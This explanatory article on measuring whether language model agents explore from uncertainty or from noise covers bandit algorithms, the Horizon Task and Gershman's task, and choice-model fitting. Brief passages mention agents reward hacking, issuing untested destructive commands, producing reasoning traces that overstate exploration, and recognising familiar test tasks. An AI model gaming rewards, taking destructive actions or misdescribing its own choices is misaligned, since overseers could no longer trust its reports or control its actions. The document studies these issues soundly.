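# Whether language model agents explore out of uncertainty or out of noise

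## What it means for an agent to explore

An agent explores when it chooses an option other than the one that currently looks best. Suppose a coding agent, a language model set up to write and run software, is fixing forty failing tests. It fixes the first six by editing files directly, but on the seventh it calls a refactoring tool it has not used before. It may have done so because it didn't know how well the tool would work, or because there is some randomness in how it picks actions. Psychologists have designed experiments to distinguish these causes in people, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, are among the researchers who have run them on language models.

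A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. The sampling temperature controls how random that pick is. At zero the sampler takes the most likely token, and at higher settings it takes unlikely ones more often. A language model agent runs the model in a loop. The model writes an action, the environment returns a result, and the model reads the result before it writes the next action. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that make plans, call tools, keep a memory and run for many steps. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, which is text they write for themselves before they answer or act.

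Several processes could have led the agent to the unfamiliar tool. It may have tried the tool to find out whether it was faster, since with more than thirty tests left, the time saved could be many times the time lost on a wasted call. Or its choices may have varied because it had little evidence about any of its methods. Or the sampler may have drawn an unlikely token at the start of the command, and the rest of the command followed from it. However, as Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out in *DORA Explorer*, temperature adds variety among tokens, while an action is a sequence of tokens, so a higher temperature may only produce the same action in different words.

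The agent may also have called the tool because it looked best, in which case it was not exploring. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tools and found that praise with no checkable content raised a tool's share of picks by about 43 percentage points. When the two listings were identical, the first-listed tool's share was still about 72 points higher. Wang ran these trials at temperature zero, so random sampling cannot explain the gap, and because the listings were identical, neither can a difference in what the models knew about the tools. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, also found that training a model further on text saturated with one provider's listing strengthened its preference for that provider. An agent may know a tool well from training even if it has not used it in the present task.

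The log entry is the same in all these cases. The causes differ in what the agent would have done if it had already known the tool well, if only one test had remained, or if someone had restored exactly the same context and let it choose again. A single action gives no evidence about what the agent would have done under those conditions.

A model's reasoning trace can be a poor guide to whether its choices gather information. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models propose batches of experiments on seven datasets from chemistry, materials and protein engineering. The models cited exploration in 92% of their traces, but their choices clustered around candidates already in the context. A second language model scored how strongly each trace leaned toward exploring. These scores had zero correlation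 with how rare the chosen options were or how far they lay from earlier ones, and only a weak positive correlation with how much new ground they covered. The beliefs expressed in the traces did match the selections well (a correlation of 0.76), so a trace can still accurately show which options a model favours.

### The bandit task and two kinds of uncertainty

To vary the conditions one at a time, researchers simplify the situation to a bandit task, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the standard version, in which an agent faces $K$ options, called arms, for $T$ rounds. Each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. It does not know the arms' average rewards. Exploration is necessary because the agent sees only the reward of the arm it picked, so it learns nothing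 about an arm it never picks.

Regret measures the cost of the choices. If $\mu(a)$ is the average reward of arm $a$, and $\mu^*$ is the average of the best arm, then

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose direct editing repairs a test 60% of the time and the refactoring tool 40% of the time. Each call to the tool then adds 0.2 to the regret. If the tool's rate is instead 80%, each round of editing adds 0.2, and an agent that only edits never learns that the tool is better.

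An agent choosing among arms with unknown success rates faces two kinds of uncertainty. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent has tried arm 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, arm 2 a thousand times with 400 successes, and arm 3 five times with 2 successes. The next pull of arm 2 is about as hard to predict as the next pull of arm 3, since each seems to succeed roughly four times in ten. But the agent knows arm 2's average much more precisely. If it started with no opinion about the arms, its belief about arm 2's average has a standard deviation of about 0.015, compared with about 0.17 for arm 3. More pulls of arm 3 would greatly reduce the uncertainty about its average, but no number of pulls would make a single outcome of either arm predictable.

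Epistemic uncertainty is the kind an agent can reduce by gathering more observations, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much it observes. Only epistemic uncertainty gives an agent a reason to explore. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) proved for a broad class of bandits that the value of exploring an arm never rises as its outcomes get noisier, because each observation is then less informative. Drift in the arm's average outcome has the opposite effect, since there is always something new to learn. An agent that explores more whenever results look erratic may therefore not be seeking information well.

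The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm outside the laboratory. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that for language model agents it depends on what the agent can do next, since the uncertainty in an ambiguous request looks irreducible until the agent can ask the user what was meant. Similarly, a test failure looks random until the agent opens the log and finds a timeout. Bandit tasks avoid the problem because the experimenter sets the randomness of each arm and knows exactly how much the agent can learn from a pull.

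### Three sources of exploration

"Uncertainty or noise" suggests two possible answers, but there are three, and each has a standard algorithm that shows it in pure form.

**An information bonus.** Here the agent adds points to an option because it knows less about it, then takes the highest total. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) does this with the top of a confidence interval. In the textbook version, with $\bar{\mu}_t(a)$ for the average reward seen so far and $n_t(a)$ for the number of times the agent has tried the arm,

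$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[\, \bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_t(a)}} \,\right].$$

In the three-arm example, with 3,000 rounds, the bonus is about 0.13 for arms 1 and 2 and about 1.8 for arm 3. (The bound is very loose, and practical versions use smaller bonuses.) UCB picks arm 3 without any randomness, although arm 1 has the better record. An arm's bonus then shrinks each time it is pulled. This is directed exploration, in which an agent chooses an option it knows less about in order to learn from it.

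**Uncertainty-scaled variability.** Thompson sampling draws one plausible average for each arm from the agent's current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) states the result in one line: the agent chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one,

$$P(A_t = a \mid \text{history}) = P(A^* = a \mid \text{history}).$$

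Russo and colleagues calculate the probabilities of choosing each of the three arms as roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The agent's choices vary while its beliefs are wide, because its draws from them scatter, and settle as evidence narrows those beliefs.

**Fixed noise.** The epsilon-greedy algorithm takes the best-looking arm most of the time and, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, picks an arm uniformly at random:

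$$P(a_t = k) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k \text{ looks best}] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, arms 2 and 3 each get 3.3% of the choices, even though a thousand trials have almost ruled out arm 2. A designer can make $\varepsilon$ decline on a schedule, but the schedule doesn't depend on what the agent has observed. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a regret bound for epsilon-greedy that grows as $T^{2/3}$, while methods that adapt their exploration to the results achieve about $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000.

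Fixed noise can still be sensitive to value. Under the softmax rule, an arm's chance of selection rises smoothly with its estimated reward, so the agent picks slightly worse arms more often than much worse ones. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (Dubois, Habicht and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between exploration strategies with ice cream. For someone whose favourite is chocolate, an information bonus leads to hibiscus, which they haven't tried, while value-sensitive noise leads mostly to Toblerone, which they like almost as much. When epsilon-greedy explores, it is as likely to pick spinach, which they already know they dislike, as any other flavour. The softmax "temperature" governs choices among arms and is separate from the sampling temperature, which governs choices among tokens.

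Choices may also look noisy because the observer failed to record something that influenced them. Analysts fit a parameter called decision noise to measure how loosely choices follow estimated values. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, stress that this parameter captures whatever the model leaves unexplained. For example, an agent that always takes the first-listed tool would look noisy to an analyst who had shuffled the list without recording the order.

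### Why Thompson sampling is the hard case

Thompson sampling is random, but its randomness comes from uncertainty, so papers classify it differently. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) gives it as an example of random exploration and UCB as an example of directed exploration. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) calls it directed, in contrast to epsilon-greedy and softmax.

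A two-armed example shows how each algorithm responds to uncertainty. The agent estimates one arm's average at 60 points and the other's at 50, and the standard deviation of its belief about each average is either 1 (well known) or 10 (barely known). UCB adds a bonus of two standard deviations, as in its Bayesian form, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The table gives the chance that each algorithm picks the arm estimated at 50.

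| What the agent knows | UCB | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms well known | 0% | about 0% | 5% |
| Only the 50-point arm barely known | 100% | 16% | 5% |
| Only the 60-point arm barely known | 0% | 16% | 5% |
| Both arms barely known | 0% | 24% | 5% |

UCB chooses the 50-point arm only when that arm is the less-known one, because its extra uncertainty is then worth 18 points, more than its 10-point deficit. Epsilon-greedy behaves the same in every row. Thompson sampling explores more when the agent knows less, but with two arms it does not matter which one is less known, so the middle rows are equal. In the third row, it leaves a promising, barely known arm for a worse one it already knows well, which an agent seeking information would have no reason to do.

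The Thompson column is symmetric because Thompson sampling depends on total uncertainty, which stays the same when the two standard deviations are swapped. For two arms with normally distributed beliefs, the probability of picking arm 1 is $\Phi(V/TU)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $V$ is arm 1's estimated value minus arm 2's, and $TU = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$ is the total uncertainty. UCB depends instead on relative uncertainty, $\sigma_1 - \sigma_2$. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) use this contrast in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* to separate the two strategies in people, and find that people mix them.

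Directed and random exploration are harder to separate with three or more arms. In an example from Russo and colleagues, Thompson sampling gives the barely known arm 3 an 18% chance of being chosen and the well-known arm 2 almost none, although both appear about equally rewarding. This lean toward the less-known option is why some researchers call the method directed. Uncertainty-scaled variability therefore needs its own name. Like fixed noise, it counts as random exploration, meaning exploration through variable choices that do not favour the less-known option, but strictly that description holds only for two arms. A real agent may combine all three sources, and its exploration profile is the mixture it uses.

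None of this vocabulary implies an inner life. "Seeking information" here means only that choices shift toward an option when less is known about it, other things being equal. UCB fits that description, though it is one line of arithmetic with no experience or desire behind it. Some papers, however, include a motive in their definition of exploration. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes it as what lets agents test uncertain actions and acquire new knowledge. Akke and colleagues go further and write that their models "sincerely intend to explore". Their measure of intent is a number between 0 and 1 that another model assigned to each trace.

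The cause of exploration matters for safety because it determines when an agent will next try something untested and what would stop it. An agent with a large information bonus favors the actions it knows least about, which may include commands whose effects nobody has checked. Reliable information about those effects can remove that preference. Uncertainty-scaled variability is greatest when the agent enters an unfamiliar system and fades as it learns, so supervision matters most at the start. Fixed noise does not fade, however well the agent knows the system. If each action has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being a destructive command, the chance of at least one in the next thousand actions is 63%. The cause also matters for reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing the intended task. An agent that finds a loophole once by chance calls for a different response than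 one that consistently favors untested ways of scoring.

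## Choosing a task that separates information seeking from noise

In an ordinary bandit task, an agent that picks good arms also learns the most about those arms. Suppose it has pulled one arm 16 times for an average of 60 points and a second arm 4 times for an average of 50. If it now pulls the second arm, noise could explain the choice because that arm has the lower average, but an information bonus could also explain it because the agent knows less about that arm. An observer can't tell from the choice which explanation is right.

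This confound between value and information has made research on the frontopolar cortex, a region at the front of the brain, hard to interpret. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) explain in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* that some neuroscientists defined exploration as choosing the more informative option and others as choosing the option with the lower value. Both groups linked exploration to this region. But in most tasks the two definitions count largely the same choices as exploration, so the region could have been involved in information seeking, noisy choice or both.

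A regret score helps even less, because it depends only on how often the agent pulled each arm. Suppose the true averages of two arms differ by 10 points. An agent that spends the first 10 of its 100 choices testing the worse arm, and then drops it, has a regret of 100. An epsilon-greedy agent that favours the better arm from the start, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, pulls the worse arm about 10 times in 100 and has the same expected regret, even though it will keep exploring at random for as long as it runs.

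### The Horizon Task

Robert Wilson and colleagues (2014) designed the Horizon Task to separate value from information. Players complete many short games, each with a new pair of slot machines to choose between.

1. The experimenter sets one machine's average at 40 or 60 points and the other's 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points away. Single payouts scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 8.
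2. The player makes four forced choices, pulling whichever machine the screen indicates. In some games this gives one payout from one machine and three from the other. In the rest it gives two from each.
3. The player then has either one free choice or six, and knows which from the start of the game.
4. The experimenter analyses the first free choice.

The forced choices fix how much the player knows about each machine, whatever the machines pay. In the one-versus-three games, the less-known machine is therefore not systematically the worse one, so noise can't explain a preference for it. In the two-versus-two games, the player has seen both machines equally often, so a player who picks the one with the lower average can't be choosing it because it is less known. The number of free choices, called the horizon, changes only what new information is worth. Later free choices are much harder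 to interpret, because players soon favour the better machine and so learn more about it. Zajkowski and colleagues found almost no correlation between value and information on the first free choice, but a strong one soon after.

The games with a single free choice serve as a baseline. A player with one choice left may prefer the less-known machine, but they aren't exploring in order to learn, because they have no later choice in which to use what they learn. They might like the unknown, or they might be optimistic. A player who expects machines to pay well will tend to overrate a machine they have seen only once, because one payout corrects that expectation less than three do. Neither cause depends on how many choices remain, so subtracting the one-choice result from the six-choice result should remove both.

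The baseline can also be strongly negative. Waltz, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, gave the task to 108 people with schizophrenia and 33 healthy volunteers. About a fifth of the patients almost never chose the less-known machine, even when it was clearly the better one. This looks like an aversion to anything uncertain, but an experimenter with only six-choice games might have attributed it to a lack of interest in information.

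*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that impatient people, who preferred a small payment now to a larger one later, showed less directed exploration. The correlation came mostly from the one-choice baseline games, where impatient people were more drawn to the less-known machine, and not from the six-choice games. The result therefore gives less support than it first seemed to for the theory that impatient people care less about the future rewards that information can bring.

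The table gives predictions for five simple agents on the first free choice. These predictions assume that the less-known machine has the higher average in half of the one-versus-three games. The "lower" machine is the one that looks lower from the payouts the agent has seen.

| Agent | Picks less-known machine (1 vs 3): one choice left | Six left | Picks lower machine (2 vs 2): one choice left | Six left |
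|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bonus only when information is useful | half | more than half | never | never |
| Constant taste for the unknown | more than half | the same | never | never |
| Thompson sampling | half | half | sometimes | the same |
| Fixed noise | half | half | sometimes | the same |
| Noise that grows with the horizon | half | half | sometimes | more often |

Thompson sampling and fixed noise give identical rows. A Thompson sampler's variability depends on its uncertainty, which is the same after the same four payouts whether it has one choice left or six. Researchers who use the Horizon Task define random exploration as the increase in variability with the horizon, so an agent that used only Thompson sampling would score zero. Comparing the two kinds of forced choices helps only a little. If the agent relies on the payouts alone, its total uncertainty is about 9.2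 points in the one-versus-three games and 8 points in the two-versus-two games, which is too small a difference for a sensitive test.

### What people do in the Horizon Task

Wilson and colleagues analysed data from 30 Princeton students who each played 320 games. With six choices left, the students picked the less-known machine half the time when its average was 8 points lower, so their information bonus was equivalent to about 8 points. In 25 of the students, this bonus was larger with six choices left than with one, and in 28, decision noise was larger. An optimal player would have a smaller information bonus and no decision noise. Inattention alone doesn't easily explain why the noise rose when exploring became useful, but this doesn't show whether the noise is truly random.

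The increase in information seeking has been less clear in later studies. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues tested 82 students, who chose the lower-paying machine in 29% of one-choice games and 36% of six-choice games. Their choices of the less-known machine rose only from 51.5% in one-choice games to 54.9% in six-choice games, which could be chance (p = 0.084), and 47 of the 82 students showed any rise.

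If the task measures information seeking and noise separately, an intervention should be able to change one without the other. Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in the right frontopolar cortex of 25 people, and applied pulses to the top of the head in a control session. Stimulating the frontopolar cortex lowered the information bonus in six-choice games by about 4.8 points and had no detectable effect on decision noise. Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017) found the reverse pattern in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*. They gave 22 people atomoxetine, a drug that raises levels of norepinephrine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The drug reduced the rise in decision noise at longer horizons and left the information bonus about the same.

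Both experiments were small, and a test with 25 people can miss a real effect on the other measure. Warren and colleagues had also predicted that the drug would make choices noisier, but it made them less noisy. The information bonus and decision noise aren't fully independent, either. In a larger sample of 277 people, Zajkowski and colleagues found that those who did more directed exploration also tended to do more random exploration (a correlation of 0.29). But the results of the two experiments would be hard to explain if the two measures captured the same thing. Tests of agents should therefore report them separately, since a single exploration score would have hidden both effects.

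### Gershman's safe and risky machines

Samuel Gershman's two-armed task (2018) can detect uncertainty-scaled variability, which the Horizon Task misses. A label marks each of the two machines as safe or risky. A safe machine pays the same amount every time, while a risky one pays varying amounts around a fixed average. In *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras had 116 people play 30 games of ten free choices each. They told participants that the labels gave no clue to which machine paid more.

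The labels matter because they change how quickly a player learns. Before the first pull, a player's uncertainty about either machine's average has a standard deviation of 10 points. One pull of a safe machine removes all of it, but one pull of a risky machine leaves about 3.7 points. When one machine is safe and the other risky, an information bonus should usually shift choices toward the risky one. Total uncertainty is higher when both machines are risky than when both are safe, so an agent whose choices become more random as total uncertainty rises should follow the estimated values less closely when both are risky. An agent with a fixed level of noise should show neither effect.

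Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras found both effects. Swapping which machine was risky shifted people's preference without significantly changing how closely their choices followed the machines' values. Changing both machines from safe to risky made people follow the values less closely, without significantly shifting their preference. The model that Tomov and colleagues fitted to this task includes UCB, Thompson sampling and plain softmax noise as special cases, so a single fit gives an estimate of how much of each an agent uses.

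The task also has weaknesses. The player chooses freely on all ten turns, so value and information become confounded again during a game, and the experimenter needs a model of learning to estimate what the player knows at each point. The labels are also only a rough guide to uncertainty, because the player knows less about a safe machine they haven't tried than about a risky one they have tried once. Some players may just like or dislike variable payouts, and the task has no one-choice games to reveal this.

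Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras raise the further possibility that people learn less well when both machines are risky. This may be a particular problem with language models, because a model that is bad at averaging noisy numbers would follow the true averages less closely in risky games. Its choices could then appear to become more variable with uncertainty when it was only making arithmetic errors.

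### The four-armed task with drifting rewards

In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) used four machines whose average payouts drifted randomly from one choice to the next. A machine that paid badly fifty choices ago may now be the best, so players have a reason to explore throughout the task. People can keep up with the drift, as in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, where participants made 300 choices and picked the best machine about 68% of the time.

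Daw and colleagues fitted three models to the choices of 14 people. Softmax, in which random choices favour machines with higher estimated payoffs, fitted much better than epsilon-greedy, in which random choices ignore those estimates. Adding an information bonus to softmax barely changed the fit, because the best-fitting bonus was negligible. The task is well suited to telling these two kinds of noise apart because four machines leave several worse options to explore, whereas two would leave only one.

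The failure to find an information bonus is weaker evidence because, as Warren and colleagues point out, the most informative machines in this task also tend to have relatively low rewards. In their brain analysis, Daw and colleagues counted a choice as exploratory if the machine had a lower estimated value, regardless of how much the player knew about it. Having four machines also makes Thompson sampling harder to distinguish from an information bonus, because Thompson sampling no longer always favours the machine with the highest estimate, according to *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*.

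### Whether the tasks agree about the same person

Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave all three tasks to the same people in two sessions six weeks apart, and 175 people completed both. Someone who seeks information in one task should also seek it in the others. For directed exploration, the correlation between Gershman's task and the drifting task was 0.39, but the Horizon Task correlated only 0.12 and 0.17 with the other two. Its measure of directed exploration was also the least consistent between sessions, scoring 0.30 (where 1 is perfect consistency) compared with about 0.51 in each of the other tasks. Counting how often people switched machines gave more consistent results than any of the fitted measures.

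The subtraction that makes the Horizon Task attractive is part of the problem, because the difference between two noisy estimates is noisier than either one. Witte and colleagues also used half the usual 160 games and didn't show players their earlier payouts, so their version may have been less reliable than the original.

Their results also cast doubt on how much information seeking these tasks provoke. In the drifting task, people avoided uncertain machines. In the Horizon Task, they avoided the less-known machine when they had one choice left and were close to indifferent when they had six, so the apparent information seeking was mostly a weaker aversion to it. That change is still evidence that people respond to how useful information is, but not that they seek out the unknown in general.

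Seeking information had little benefit in the Horizon Task. Witte and colleagues found that, with their own payouts, pulling the less-known machine on the first free choice never changed which machine looked better. With payouts from the brain-stimulation study, it led to a more accurate view in only 9.3% of the relevant games. Directed exploration had no effect on earnings, so a regret score would not have detected it.

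When testing a language model, a tester can partly overcome low reliability by running far more games than a person would play. But more games won't make results from different tasks agree, so a tester who finds an information bonus in one task should describe it as a result about that task until another task confirms it.

### Setting up a test for a language model

The choice of task depends on what the tester wants to know.

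| Question about the agent | Task | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does it favour less-known options when it can use what it learns? | Horizon Task | Thompson sampling and fixed noise look the same |
| Do its choices vary more when it knows less? | Gershman's task | Poor averaging looks like uncertainty-scaled variability |
| Does it return to neglected options as conditions change? | Drifting four-armed task | Value and information move together |

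A tester needs at least the first two to estimate a whole exploration profile. The Horizon Task is the better starting point because its main result is a comparison of two percentages, which requires no model of learning.

Human studies are a poor guide to how many games a model should play, because they pool many people. The 30 students in the original study played 9,600 games in total, whereas one model with one prompt is more like a single participant. Waltz and colleagues used 30 games for each combination of horizon and forced choices. With that many games from a single model, the standard error on a change in its choices would be about 13 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, a tester needs about 390 games per combination, or about 1,600 in total. Detecting a rise as small as the one in Sadeghiyeh and colleagues' students would require about 3,400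 games per combination.

These figures assume that every game uses fresh payouts and starts in a new context. A tester can sharpen the comparison by giving the model the same four payouts twice, once with one choice left and once with six. Unlike a person, who might remember the first version, a model in a new context has no record of it. For the other two tasks, the tester can first simulate an agent with a known profile and check how many games the analysis needs to recover that profile.

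Witte and colleagues recommend bringing the machines' average payouts closer together and making rewards noisier, as long as players can still do better than chance. Before running the model, the tester should simulate a good player and confirm that pulling the less-known machine often changes the player's later choices. It's also better to score choices against the averages the model has seen than against the true ones. If the true averages differ by 4 points and the model has seen two payouts from each machine, the worse machine will look better about 31% of the time, and picking it in those cases isn't a noisy choice.

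The original task kept all earlier payouts on the screen. When Zajkowski and colleagues removed them, players gave too much weight to recent payouts and to prior expectations, probably because they had to rely on memory. A prompt for a language model should therefore list every payout beside its machine, along with the number of choices left. That number should be the only difference between the one-choice and six-choice prompts. The tester should also vary where the single payout from the less-known machine appears in the list, since a model might give extra weight to whatever it read last.

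A useful second version of the task states each machine's average and how many times it has been seen. If the model looks much less noisy in this version, some of the apparent noise came from bad arithmetic. The tester can also ask, in separate contexts, which machine has fewer payouts and how many choices remain. If the model often gets these wrong, its choices are weak evidence about exploration.

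These tasks have been public for years, and Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras printed their instructions word for word. A model that read about the Horizon Task in training may reproduce the published human result without weighing information. To check for this, the tester can replace the slot machines with suppliers or delivery routes, change the scale of the rewards, and use two and five forced observations instead of one and three. If the model leans toward the less-known option only in the published version, it has probably recognised the task. Asking the model whether it knows the task is a weaker check, because familiarity could affect its choices even if it says no.

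A stronger check keeps the familiar wording but makes what the agent learns useless for later choices. The prompt still offers six free choices but says that two new machines will replace the current pair after the first choice. An agent that seeks information for later use should now behave as though it had one choice left. If it still favours the less-known machine as strongly as in the ordinary six-choice games, it is responding to the number six or to a remembered pattern, not to the value of what it could learn.

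## Fitting a choice model and reading its parameters

The simplest result of the Horizon Task is a pair of percentages, but each percentage depends on both the information bonus and decision noise. An agent that picks an equally good but less-known machine 60% of the time might have a bonus of 2 points and little noise, or 8 points and four times as much noise. Researchers separate the two with a choice model, an equation that turns what the agent has seen into a probability for each choice. They fit the model by finding the parameter values that make the agent's actual choices most probable.

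### The Horizon Task model

For the first free choice between machines $a$ and $b$, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, write the standard model as

$$P(\text{choose } a) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\Delta R + \alpha\,\Delta I + B}{\eta}\right)}.$$

$\Delta R$ is the average payout seen from $a$ minus the average seen from $b$. $\Delta I$ is $+1$ if the agent has seen fewer payouts from $a$ than from $b$, $-1$ if it has seen more, and 0 if it has seen the same number. The fit estimates the information bonus $\alpha$, the side bias $B$ (a preference for one position regardless of payout) and the decision noise $\eta$, all in reward points.

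Suppose one machine looks 4 points worse than the other and is also the less-known of the two, and there is no side bias. An agent with a bonus of 6 and noise of 4 gives that machine a score of $(-4+6)/4 = 0.5$, which the logistic function converts to a 62% chance of choosing it. An agent with no bonus and noise of 8 gives it a score of $-4/8 = -0.5$, or a 38% chance.

| Agent | Worse-looking machine is less known | Both equally well known |
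|---|---|---|
| Bonus 6, noise 4 | 62% | 27% |
| Bonus 0, noise 8 | 38% | 38% |

With equal information, the bonus has no effect on the choice, and the second agent picks the worse-looking machine more often. But only the first agent picks it more than half the time in any condition. Noise alone can't do this, because more noise only moves the probability toward one half. With noise of 100, the second agent would still pick the worse-looking machine 49% of the time. So if an agent picks a worse-looking, less-known machine in well over half of a large set of games, with the sides balanced, something other than noise is making that choice more likely. The cause is usually a bonus, but the analyst should check that the machine also looks worse by the agent's own estimate, which may differ if the agent gives extra weight to the latest payout.

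The rule holds only for two options. Suppose an agent knows that two arms each average 10 points, and estimates that a third averages 9, with a standard deviation of 10. Thompson sampling picks the third arm about 46% of the time and each of the others about 27%, so it most often picks the arm with the lowest estimated average.

The two parameters also have different effects on a plot of how often the agent picks the less-known machine against $\Delta R$, which is an S-shaped curve. A larger bonus moves the point where the agent is indifferent, while more noise makes the curve flatter. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions* found both changes in people when the horizon went from one choice to six.

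Ordinary logistic regression of the choices on $\Delta R$ and $\Delta I$ is enough to fit the model. The coefficient on $\Delta R$ is $1/\eta$, the coefficient on $\Delta I$ is $\alpha/\eta$, and the intercept is $B/\eta$. Dividing the $\Delta I$ coefficient and the intercept by the $\Delta R$ coefficient gives the bonus $\alpha$ and the side bias $B$ in points. Some papers report noise as a standard deviation, and a logistic noise of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.3, so noise values from different papers are comparable only if they use the same scale.

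If choices barely follow the payouts, the coefficient on $\Delta R$ is close to zero, and dividing by it can produce a very large bonus. Suppose an agent picks the less-known machine 57% of the time when the two look equal. With noise of 4 that implies a bonus of about 1 point, but with noise of 80 it implies about 23.

At the other extreme, an agent may have almost no noise. If it takes the less-known machine whenever that machine looks less than 6 points worse, and never otherwise, the regression coefficients grow without limit. The tester can then conclude only that the bonus lies between two of the tested gaps, and can narrow that range by adding games with gaps near the switching point.

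### Comparing a short horizon with a long one

A positive bonus in six-choice games doesn't by itself show that the agent is seeking information. Suppose two agents both have noise of 4. The first has a bonus of 6 points at both horizons, while the second has a bonus of $-4$ with one choice left and $+2$ with six. When the machines look equal, the first agent picks the less-known one 82% of the time at either horizon. The second picks it 27% of the time with one choice left and 62% with six. Only the second agent changes its behaviour when information becomes useful, even though the first picks the less-known machine more often in both conditions.

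Analysts therefore fit the model separately at each horizon and report the changes, $\alpha_6-\alpha_1$ and $\eta_6-\eta_1$. Subtracting the one-choice values removes any constant preference for unknown options and, as Warren and colleagues note, how variable a person's choices are in general. The raw values are worth reporting too, because an agent with a large constant bonus will still try unknown options.

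Some analyses skip the model and count every choice of the less-observed option as directed exploration. This goes wrong in several ways:

- In balanced one-versus-three games, an agent with no bonus picks the less-known machine half the time. The count would label all of those choices directed.
- Sometimes the less-observed machine is also the one that looks better, so choosing it is not exploration at all.
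- When an agent chooses freely, its favourite arm soon becomes the well-known one. An epsilon-greedy agent with two arms and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ then picks the other arm in 10% of its choices. The count would call every one of these directed, although they are pure chance.

Zajkowski and colleagues avoid most of this by using the change in the count between horizons as their model-free measure. Even the change can mislead if noise also changes. For example, an agent with a constant bonus of 6 points, facing observed gaps of 4, 8, 12, 20 and 30 points in each direction equally often, picks the less-known machine 61% of the time with noise of 4 and 57% with noise of 16. If its noise rises with the horizon, its information seeking will seem to fall even though the bonus has stayed the same.

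Luo and colleagues pooled Horizon Task data from 1,392 people and found that the fitted bonus and the fitted noise were both larger with six choices left (p < 0.001 for each). The pooled data provide much stronger evidence for a horizon effect on information seeking than the small studies could separately.

### Gershman's probit model

The Horizon Task model has a single noise parameter for each fit, so it can't tell whether noise grows with uncertainty. The model for Gershman's task, which Tomov and colleagues also use, has a separate term for this:

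$$P(\text{choose arm 1}) = \Phi\left(w_1 V + w_2\,RU + w_3\,\frac{V}{TU}\right).$$

As before, $V$ is the difference in estimated value, $RU$ is relative uncertainty and $TU$ is total uncertainty. The weight $w_2$ measures directed exploration, and $w_3$ measures uncertainty-scaled variability, because dividing by $TU$ reduces the effect of the value difference when total uncertainty is high. If both are zero, only $w_1$ remains and the agent has fixed noise. A pure Thompson sampler has $w_3 = 1$ and the other two weights at zero.

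In the next table, arm 1 looks 2 points worse ($V=-2$), and each entry is the chance of choosing it. The columns differ in how much the agent knows about each arm.

| Agent | SDs 4 and 1 | SDs 8 and 5 | SDs 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bonus ($w_1=0.2$, $w_2=0.3$) | 69% | 69% | 10% |
| Thompson sampling ($w_3=1$) | 31% | 42% | 31% |
| Fixed noise ($w_1=0.2$) | 34% | 34% | 34% |

Between the first two columns, $RU$ stays at 3 while $TU$ rises from 4.1 to 9.4. Only the Thompson sampler's choice probability changes, moving toward one half. In the third column the two standard deviations are swapped, so $TU$ is the same as in the first column but $RU$ is $-3$. Compared with the first column, only the choice probability of the agent with the information bonus changes. A test needs both comparisons because either one alone fails to distinguish two of the agents.

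The Horizon Task model uses averages that anyone can read off the screen. This model also needs the agent's uncertainty, which nobody observes, so the analyst simulates an ideal learner that sees the same payouts. If the learner's belief about an arm has mean $Q$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and single payouts have variance $s^2$, then a payout $r$ changes the belief to

$$Q \leftarrow Q + k\,(r-Q), \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow (1-k)\,\sigma^2, \qquad k=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

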